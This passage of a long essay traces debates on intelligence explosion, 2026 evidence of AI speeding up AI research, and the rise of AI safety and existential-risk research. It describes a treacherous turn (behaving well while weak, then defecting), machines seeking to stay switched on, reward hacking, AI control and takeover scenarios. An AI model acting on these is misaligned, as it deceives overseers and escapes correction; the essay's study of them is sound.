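Two years later, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson used a different method and reached a more dramatic result. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he called modes, matched the data well.

| Mode | Doubling time | How much faster than the last |
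|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | About 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another mode appeared and growth sped up by a factor of 144 or 246, as it did in the earlier transitions, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) to between 9 and 16 days.

The arithmetic is right, but it starts from a generous doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years. The 6.3 years comes from Hanson's fitted curve, in which industry is still gaining on older kinds of production. Starting from 23 years, the same ratios give a doubling time of five to eight and a half weeks for the next mode. The pattern also rests on only two transitions, and nobody has good figures for the output of foragers. Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly"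 pointed to a new mode within a century.

Hanson's growth modes are consistent with his 1998 objection. Growth within each mode is exponential, as it is when p is 1. The simple equation leaves out the change in growth rate when a new mode begins. In practice, this may differ little from an explosion, because an economy that doubles every ten days would double 36 times in a year.

### Uploads

Hanson's main candidate for the next mode is uploading. He described its economics in *If Uploads Come First*, which *Extropy* published in 1994, and at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for brain emulation.

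Today, the number of machines can double much faster than the number of workers. If a company buys more machines without hiring anyone, each additional machine adds less to output, because nobody is free to use it. Uploading removes this limit, because once a skilled worker exists as software, a company can make as many copies of her as it can afford computers to run. The numbers of machines and workers then double together, and output doubles with them.

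Copying also drives wages down. Suppose an uploaded engineer's work is worth $50 an hour and the computer that runs her costs $5 an hour. Companies will make more copies until competition brings the wage close to $5, which is too little for any biological human to live on. In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles every month or so, uploads do nearly all the work, and humans live on their investments. If those investments keep pace with the economy, they grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But people who own nothing when the change begins don't share in this growth.

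### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these two views at length in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they both wrote for. MIRI later collected the posts in a book. Yudkowsky expected an AI project to improve its machine from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, an event he called "foom".

He gave two main reasons. The first was that small differences in brain design can matter enormously. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, with much the same parts, yet humans went to the moon. Evolution produced this improvement without any apparent slowdown, so he saw no sign that a designer would meet steeply diminishing returns just above the human level.

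His second reason was that no earlier tool had redesigned the mind using it. Writing and computers helped people think but left the brain as it was. An AI could apply each improvement to the system that would look for the next one. In his 2008 chapter on global risk, he compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new neutrons on average, so the reaction grew. At 0.9994 it would have died out. Similarly, if each improvement makes possible another one k times as large, the improvements add up to only ten times the first when k is 0.9, but their total has no limit when k is 1 or more.

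Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would almost certainly either stall or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The equation supports only part of this. Exponential growth does require p to be exactly 1, but lower values do not make a machine stall. With p at 1/2, its intelligence has grown to about 2,600 times the original level by t = 100 and is still rising. A wide range of values gives large gains at a pace that people might be able to follow.

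Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which tells investors that its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon outgrow the world economy. Investors would be right to doubt this, because companies that make good tools usually earn more by selling them. He suggested the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a real example. Engelbart's group built the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to help it build better tools. These tools changed the world, but his group did not take it over. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, since a better mouse does little to help anyone invent the next device.

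They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought a capable mind mostly needs a great deal of knowledge and many specialised skills, more than anyone could produce alone in a few weeks. He expected different groups to develop different parts and trade them. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how minds work, and doubted that early AIs of different designs could exchange skills, just as two people can't swap pieces of their brains.

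Hanson had a good answer to the chimpanzee example. In 1998 he had attributed human success to language, which lets people share discoveries. A person who grew up without any culture would not go to the moon either. On this view, humans overtook other animals by pooling what they learned, so the example is at least as good evidence for the power of trade between minds as for the power of a single superior brain.

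But Hanson's evidence also has a gap, because all his data on growth come from a world in which brains hardly changed. The data show what happened when people had better tools, so they provide little evidence about what would happen once the tools could do the inventing.

### Why a small lead might matter

Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the others. The future would then depend on the goals of a single machine that no competitor could restrain, so he wanted researchers to solve the problem of its goals before that happened.

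In Hanson's view, no single mistake decides everything, because an upload or AI that stole or killed would face many others that wanted to protect their own property. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that people should care more about whether such beings obey the law than whether they share human values. For example, a retired person does not need her neighbours to love her as long as they respect her right to her pension.

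This scenario could also end in disaster. Humans would own a shrinking share of a very large economy and contribute almost no work to it. Hanson expected the newcomers to leave human property alone because attacking it would undermine the laws they use among themselves. That is plausible while the same laws protect everyone, but powerful groups have often written separate rules for people who could not resist. If the economy doubled every month, a legislature that took a year to respond would face an economy about 4,000 times as large as the one it had debated.

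Fast growth also makes it harder for rivals to stay equal. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every ten days, about 500 times as capable. Hanson's own growth modes could therefore produce the kind of dominance he considered unlikely, unless the leader shares its improvements or others copy them within days.

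### How their views have changed

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his view, because one simple design had quickly surpassed knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task and that success at it shows little about general intelligence.

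Language models have since contradicted parts of both men's forecasts. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But he expected many specialised tools, and one general design now handles law, chemistry and programming. The uploaded human brains he expected do not yet exist. Yudkowsky had in mind a small team with a deep insight, but the developers of language models are large companies that spend billions on computers.

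Hanson restated his doubts in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay for *Quillette*. He argued that the disaster Yudkowsky describes could happen only if an AI found a far better way of improving itself than anyone else had found, if it became much more powerful without its owners noticing, and if its goals changed so much that it was willing to kill them. He thought past experience made each of these unlikely, and the combination more so. He did expect machines to replace most workers eventually, and suggested insurance against it. He also thought people should regard AIs as descendants, who will differ from us as we differ from our ancestors.

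His list is a fair description of the 2008 scenario, but it fits Yudkowsky's later argument less well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the machine's goals do not need to change, because training never gave it the intended ones. The book's conclusion also does not require a takeoff of a few weeks. A superintelligence that nobody can stop would be as dangerous after ten years of gradual progress as after ten days. Speed still matters, because ten years would give researchers much more time to study weaker systems and test whether their methods work.

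### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until recently neither man could test his view directly, because people did nearly all AI research. In 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

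This result counts against the simplest version of Hanson's objection. If steady exponential progress appears on the index as a straight line, a steeper line means that the growth rate has risen. In the equation, that happens only when p is above 1. But the equation describes a machine working alone, while Anthropic also had human researchers and a growing number of computers. A tool that doubled everyone's speed once would also make the line steeper, but progress would then continue at the new rate. A single doubling of the pace is therefore consistent with either a one-time speedup or continuing acceleration. The case for an explosion will be much stronger if the growth rate keeps rising as the models improve.

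The effect on individual researchers may be larger than the overall figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a twofold acceleration:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress, so they must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
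2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery without more computers requires four times the work, and tripling it requires nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and Cotra guesses that it now multiplies researchers' work by about ten.

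The third step is Hanson's 1998 objection, which here raises the amount of help that acceleration requires but does not prevent it. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, close to her estimate. But people tend to overstate such gains. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the users reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

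Bottlenecks explain much of that difference. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on other work, and needs both in equal measure. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she could only double her output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what could explain Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold. If code and other work depend strongly on each other, additional code was worth little and researchers had moved their time to other tasks, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast. Otherwise, coding had sped up much less and additional code was worth a lot. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

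Bottlenecks may still be some way off. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot examine the reasons because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported from the company's figures that OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own. But OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

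A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

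In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) takes these figures to refute forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he calculates that the best models should complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80 per cent reliability. OpenAI's own data imply a figure of about 12 minutes, 133 times smaller. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats benchmark results as a measure of real work. But unreliable agents can still speed up research if checking their work is much quicker than doing it. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. His figures do not cover Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

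### Can machines choose what to study?

For self-improvement to continue without people, machines must also decide which questions are worth asking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

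METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers immediately, but it may take a year to learn whether a new direction of research was a good choice.

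If people must still do a fifth of the work and nothing can replace it, research can become at most five times as fast, however good the machines are at the rest. This supports Hanson for as long as the fifth remains, but the limit may not be permanent. If machines gradually learn to do more of the work, until people do only a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times. Progress could therefore look ordinary until quite late.

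Kapoor and colleagues also expect slow institutions to limit how quickly AI changes society. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. This resembles Hanson's example of electricity and More's expectation of a surge, and it is a strong argument that AI's benefits will spread slowly. Slow institutions offer less protection from a hostile machine. Regulators can delay a company that wants their approval, but an AI doesn't need their approval to break into computers or build a weapon.

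### One leader or many?

The evidence from 2026 is clearer on speed than on whether one project will pull ahead. Several companies are building comparable systems, as Hanson expected, and those systems are improving over months, not hours. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that METR might otherwise have made available and that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, a discovery made in one company's system helps with another's, which supports Hanson's view that improvements can spread.

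But advances spread only if somebody sells, publishes or leaks them, and Anthropic chose secrecy. UberTool's investors would have expected it to sell its best tools. AI companies do sell access to their models, but a competitor may be buying an older tool while the leader already uses a newer one for its own research.

Secrecy also delays warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on 5 November, almost four months later. At the present pace of progress, outsiders can still use a warning that arrives this late. If capability doubled every month, the models would be about fourteen times as capable by publication as the ones METR had judged.

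## How did the discussion become a field of research?

A field of research needs shared questions and concepts, somewhere to publish, a way to train newcomers, paid jobs and funding. In 2000 the people discussing the singularity and human extinction had shared questions, several mailing lists and a few small institutes. No university had a centre for the subject, and a student who wanted to learn about it had to read the mailing lists.

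### A definition and a journal

Bostrom published his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had started four years earlier as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Beard and Torres date the field from this paper, although the philosopher John Leslie had already written a book on human extinction and the astronomer Martin Rees published another in 2003.

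Besides defining existential risk, the paper named four kinds of disaster. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. The other three, "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", are failures to become posthuman or to realise much of posthumanity's potential, so the classification made most sense to readers who already took transhumanism seriously. Bostrom also proposed "Maxipok", the rule that people should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. This gave specialists in asteroids and AI a common measure for comparing, at least in principle, how much each of them was reducing the danger.

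### Posts in Oxford, summits in California

The first university posts came in 2005, when Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute was part of a new school funded by James Martin, a wealthy author of books on computing.

The Singularity Institute in California had started five years earlier but for a long time did little except support Yudkowsky's research. It hired an executive director in 2004, and in February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000. That year the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The summit became an annual event where scientists and investors heard about AI and its dangers, and it gave the institute much of its access to rich and influential people.

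In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Its editors grouped the dangers into natural ones, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The subject now had an academic publisher and contributors from outside transhumanism, including astronomers and specialists in nuclear policy, who wrote alongside Yudkowsky and Hanson.

Bostrom's institute held a conference on the same subject that summer and asked the participants to estimate the probability of various catastrophes. The median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology each received 5 per cent, more than any other cause. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are not a representative sample, but the answers suggest that the early field still worried about Drexler's machines as much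 as about AI.

People entering the field trained mostly by reading blogs. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote almost daily about probability, common errors of reasoning, ethics and AI, first on *Overcoming Bias* and then on LessWrong. He thought humanity might have only one chance to get AI right, so he wanted readers who could reason well without having to learn from failure. His essays became a kind of curriculum. Meanwhile, academics in "machine ethics" were studying how to make less powerful machines behave well, but they had little contact with Yudkowsky and his readers.

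The Singularity Institute began to look more like a research organisation after 2011, when a new director, Luke Muehlhauser, introduced its first strategic plan. By March 2012 it expected to publish more peer-reviewed work that year than in the previous eleven years combined. It gave up the word "singularity" when it sold its summits to Singularity University, a company that Kurzweil had co-founded, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

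### Effective altruism

Most of the money came from effective altruism, the movement concerned with doing the most good. Its founders, who included the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, at first concentrated on global poverty. According to Beard and Torres, the movement has no built-in commitment to transhumanism. It reached existential risk by another argument:

1. A person's welfare matters equally wherever, and whenever, that person lives.
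2. If humanity survives, most people who will ever live have not been born yet.
3. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so even a small reduction in its probability may do more good than helping people now.

This is the reasoning behind longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The second step is an if-then claim, and philosophers dispute whether preventing a life from beginning is a loss.

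The argument can also produce numbers too large to be useful. In a calculation that Beard and Torres quote, Bostrom supposed that the future might contain 10⁵⁴ years of experience and gave this a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He then valued lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) at a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰). His own figures give 10³² years, or about 10³⁰ lives of a hundred years each, which is ten billion times more. The slip does not affect his conclusion. This is a reason to be wary of the method, because if an error that large makes no difference, ordinary evidence about a project will hardly make any.

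For everyday decisions, effective altruists used a more practical test. They asked how important, tractable and neglected a problem was. Neglect matters because extra money usually achieves more where there is little of it. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends a million a year, but adds only 0.1 per cent to one that spends a billion. Almost nobody was working on AI safety, so it did well on this test even among people who thought something else was more likely to cause a disaster.

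Not all donors accepted the case immediately. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute. He doubted both its main arguments and its ability to carry out its plans. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then led, gave the renamed institute $500,000 that year, despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

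New centres opened quickly, some with money from effective altruists:

| Institution | Opened | Founders | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | Risk analysis |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | Several global risks |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston area | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others | Research grants and campaigns |
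| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | Stuart Russell | Technical AI safety |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 2018 | Hilary Greaves | Philosophy and economics of the long run |

Price is a philosopher, Tegmark a physicist and Russell a leading AI researcher. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. Beard and Torres consider this supply of money and people effective altruism's most important contribution to the field. They also suspect that some researchers withheld criticism because they feared losing funding.

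### *Superintelligence* and the AI companies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put two decades of arguments from mailing lists, blogs and working papers into a book from a university press. It also helped to establish a vocabulary. "Instrumental convergence" means that machines with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A "treacherous turn" happens when a machine behaves well while it is weak, because it expects to be stopped otherwise, and changes its behaviour once it is too strong to be stopped.

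Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants.

The founders of several AI companies had connections with the same circle, and left records of them.

Shane Legg argued with Yudkowsky in blog comments in 2008. In 2010, he and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Thiel and Tallinn were early investors. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

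**OpenAI.** In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post, he thanked Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. That May, in an email later released in a lawsuit, he told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed starting a laboratory, which became OpenAI. Vinge had earlier used the same reasoning to explain why bans would fail.

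**Anthropic.** Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In its statement on the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first announced funding round, which raised $124 million.

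Émile Torres co-wrote the history of the three waves and worked within the movement for ten years before becoming one of its critics. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres said that without transhumanism and related ideologies, people would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things people can) at all. The records show that the founders knew these ideas, took them seriously and raised money from people who shared them, but not that nobody else would have tried. Turing and Good had expected such machines decades earlier, and the neural networks that made the companies' progress possible came largely from university researchers outside this circle. The movement probably affected who started the race and when more than whether it happened.

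### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide research on existential risk up to 2020 into three waves.

| Wave | Began | Values | What its researchers ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | 2002 | Posthuman potential and the greatest total well-being | What could cause a disaster, and how can we remove the cause? |
| Longtermist | After 2009 | The greatest expected value over the long run | Where would extra effort do the most good? |
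| Systems-based | Mid-2010s | Several ethical views | How do dangers combine with weaknesses in society? |

In the first wave, researchers typically followed a chain of events from one trigger to a catastrophe and looked for a place to break it. This works best when there are few such chains. Researchers in the third wave pay more attention to what makes a society fragile. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed that a global catastrophe involves the failure of a critical system, some way for the harm to spread worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit it. Nobody can stop a huge volcanic eruption, and winds will carry the debris around the world, but governments can store food and agree beforehand not to block exports. Their choices may determine whether bad harvests become a famine that threatens civilisation.

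The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann also complained that researchers preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline. Soil erosion and the loss of fresh water are slow and involve many disciplines, so they attracted less attention. *Afterword* (Beard, 2023) describes the change as a move from studying separate risks to studying a single risk with connected causes.

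Many scholars moved between the waves without feeling that they had changed their minds, and Beard and Torres do not present the waves as separate groups or as stages that replaced one another. Sandberg, for example, was a transhumanist on the Extropians list, worked at Bostrom's institute as effective altruism grew around it, and later helped write one of the classifications that Beard and Torres place in the third wave. That classification sorts defences into preventing a catastrophe, responding to it and surviving its worst effects.

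The scheme is more useful for sorting ideas than for dating them. It comes from members of the third wave, and Beard acknowledges that others tell the history differently. Their account stops in 2020, and since then most new attention has gone to AI. AI is one technology and largely one cause, so the fastest-growing part of the field has returned to the kind of question the third wave wanted to move beyond.

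### How the AI safety community works

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is the largest study of this newer community so far. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group of people with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

Ahmed, who did the research while she was at Princeton, explained how they worked in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. They began in 2022 with the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then supporting many AI safety projects. They looked at who was doing this work, interviewed participants and studied what the community published. Their analysis covers four activities through which it recruits members and develops its ideas:

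- **Online forums and career advice.** 80,000 Hours, a career service for effective altruists, lists jobs by the problem they address, including posts at AI companies.
- **Forecasting.** Members put probabilities and dates on future AI, which makes a speculative subject easier to discuss and to act on.
- **Research papers.** Many appear on web forums without peer review, so others can build on them within days.
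- **Prize competitions.** The Future Fund, for example, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates about AI.

The paper opens by describing a typical path, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and government bring the community's ideas with them.

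Most members Ahmed met had studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. They had often read the same three books: *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism. She found most of them very earnest. But taking part is poor evidence of what someone believes. Some people wore effective altruist merchandise while saying they weren't effective altruists and just liked the community. Ahmed told Hendrix that professors also accepted Future Fund grants that released them from teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money.

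*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe the risk of a monoculture. A close-knit group with its own jargon relies heavily on trust and reputation, and outsiders find its claims hard to challenge. As a remedy, the paper proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and document their tests.

The study started from a fund run by committed effective altruists, so it was bound to find many of them, and it cannot show how much of all AI safety research they produce. Jargon, fast publication and strong networks are also common in young fields and do not make the conclusions wrong, but they do affect how much weight a consensus deserves. Agreement among people who have read the same books and depend on the same few donors is weaker evidence than agreement among people who came to the subject separately.

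FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. The community kept growing because ChatGPT, released the same month, brought it far more attention than the fund had. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Philanthropists also pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms, and she worries that some of these journalists bring the community's assumptions with them.

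Effective altruists recommended AI safety partly because it was neglected. Ahmed points out that it no longer is, so by their own criteria another million dollars should achieve less than it once did, unless the problem has turned out to be more important or easier to work on than they thought.

### What AI safety kept and what it dropped

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others. They turned the fear of machines with the wrong goals into five problems that programmers could study on ordinary software. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

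1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
2. Reward hacking: its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
3. Scalable oversight: its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from limited feedback what to throw away.
4. Safe exploration: while it experiments with ways of mopping, it must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
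5. Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and now has to work in a factory.

The paper deliberately avoided relying on extreme scenarios, and nobody has to believe in a singularity to work on these problems. Reward hacking is nevertheless a small version of Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with smiling faces. In both cases the machine pursues the measure its makers chose rather than what they meant by it. The change made AI safety acceptable in ordinary computer science and let researchers run experiments where they had only had thought experiments before.

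Other ideas from the transhumanist period had different fates:

| Early idea | Later history |
|---|---|
| A machine with the wrong goals | The central problem of alignment research |
| Locking up a superintelligence | "AI control", which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is untrustworthy |
| Intelligence explosion | Warning thresholds for automated AI research in company policies |
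| Nanotechnology weapons | Level with AI in the 2008 survey, but without an estimate of their own in *The Precipice* (2020) |
| Uploading | Absent from the 2016 agenda |
| Posthumanity as the goal | Still part of Bostrom's definition, but not needed for technical work |

The field mostly kept the earlier discussions' concern with danger and dropped their hopes, such as becoming posthuman. Individual researchers may still have such hopes, but a great deal of current safety research doesn't mention them.

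Companies kept the concern with catastrophe in particular. *Whose Safety?* (2026) credits this concern with shaping the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, and objects that companies design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Company research also reflects what is practical. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the published work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach, to identify research that others may need to support. One approach, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, suits universities because it does not require the largest models and produces publishable results. Such incentives influence what people study, as do their views on what is most dangerous.

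University research has broadened more. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that much of the work concerns the reliability and security of current systems. Governments came to the subject later, through public safety and national security. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute also funds outside research, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists it as a funder alongside Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The field once depended on a few rich sympathisers and now also receives public money, though private donors remain important.

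### One field or several?

AI safety passes all five tests of a field. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that the field had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at larger AI meetings. *Math for AI safety* now lists ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, along with a regular series of workshops and at least seven research organisations. Two programmes, MATS and SPAR, pair newcomers with mentors for a first project. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that many academics remain suspicious of the field because it developed mostly outside universities.

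The field's members agree less about the questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety researchers, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more researchers opposed it than the interviewer had expected. The sample is too small to measure opinion across the field, but it shows that researchers do not all share one doctrine.

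Philosophers disagree even about what "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the simple answer that it includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, research on biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as research on AI takeover does. Many researchers instead reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks, or treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, like the study of aircraft failures.

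Most people who study bias and discrimination belong to a community separate from AI safety, usually called AI ethics. *Mind the Gap!* found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. The two communities could share some problems. For example, a hiring program that learns the prejudices in old records and a robot that hides a mess both do what they were trained to do, with results nobody wanted. But safety and ethics are not one field, because their researchers seldom work together.

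Existential risk studies, the third case, overlaps with AI safety in its donors, its definition of catastrophe and some of its people, but it now also covers volcanoes, disease, food supply and government. A volcanologist and an interpretability researcher need not read the same journals, use the same methods or share a view of humanity's future. AI safety and existential risk studies are therefore better described as two fields with a common origin than as one. AI safety is by far the larger of the two. AI ethics is a neighbouring field that developed separately.

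Much of the field's work began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the university closed it in April 2024. By then, other institutions employed people to study every major subject it had worked on.

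## Should people who hope for longer lives hurry AI or delay it?

Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky both want technology to end ageing. More wants AI development to continue, partly because AI might end ageing in time to help people now alive. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI development because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone first. Someone who hopes for a much longer life still has to decide how dangerous superintelligence is, how much safer a delay would make it, and whose lives count.

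The case for hurrying AI starts with the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. A superintelligence might cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, whose risk of dying without it is small on any one day but accumulates.

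### What a year's delay costs

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) reports that about 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of some 8.2 billion, or 0.77 per cent. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them and that a failed one would kill everyone. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.77 per cent of the people alive, so it would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than about 8 points.

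This simple version slightly favours speed. The launch might have failed, so people who die during the delay lose only a chance of rescue. If the chance of extinction is p, the break-even point is about 0.77 × (1 − p) percentage points, or roughly 0.4 at p = 50 per cent. The more dangerous superintelligence is, the less people lose by waiting a year.

The calculation also rests on three assumptions:

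- Only people alive now count.
- Success ends death, and does so at once.
- Every death is equally bad.

The second assumption is optimistic about AI. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even point would halve. Clinical trials and manufacturing might also delay the cures, so getting superintelligence a year earlier might bring them forward by less than a year. More himself argued in 1998 that superintelligence would change the world slowly, and if he was right, there is less to gain by hurrying.

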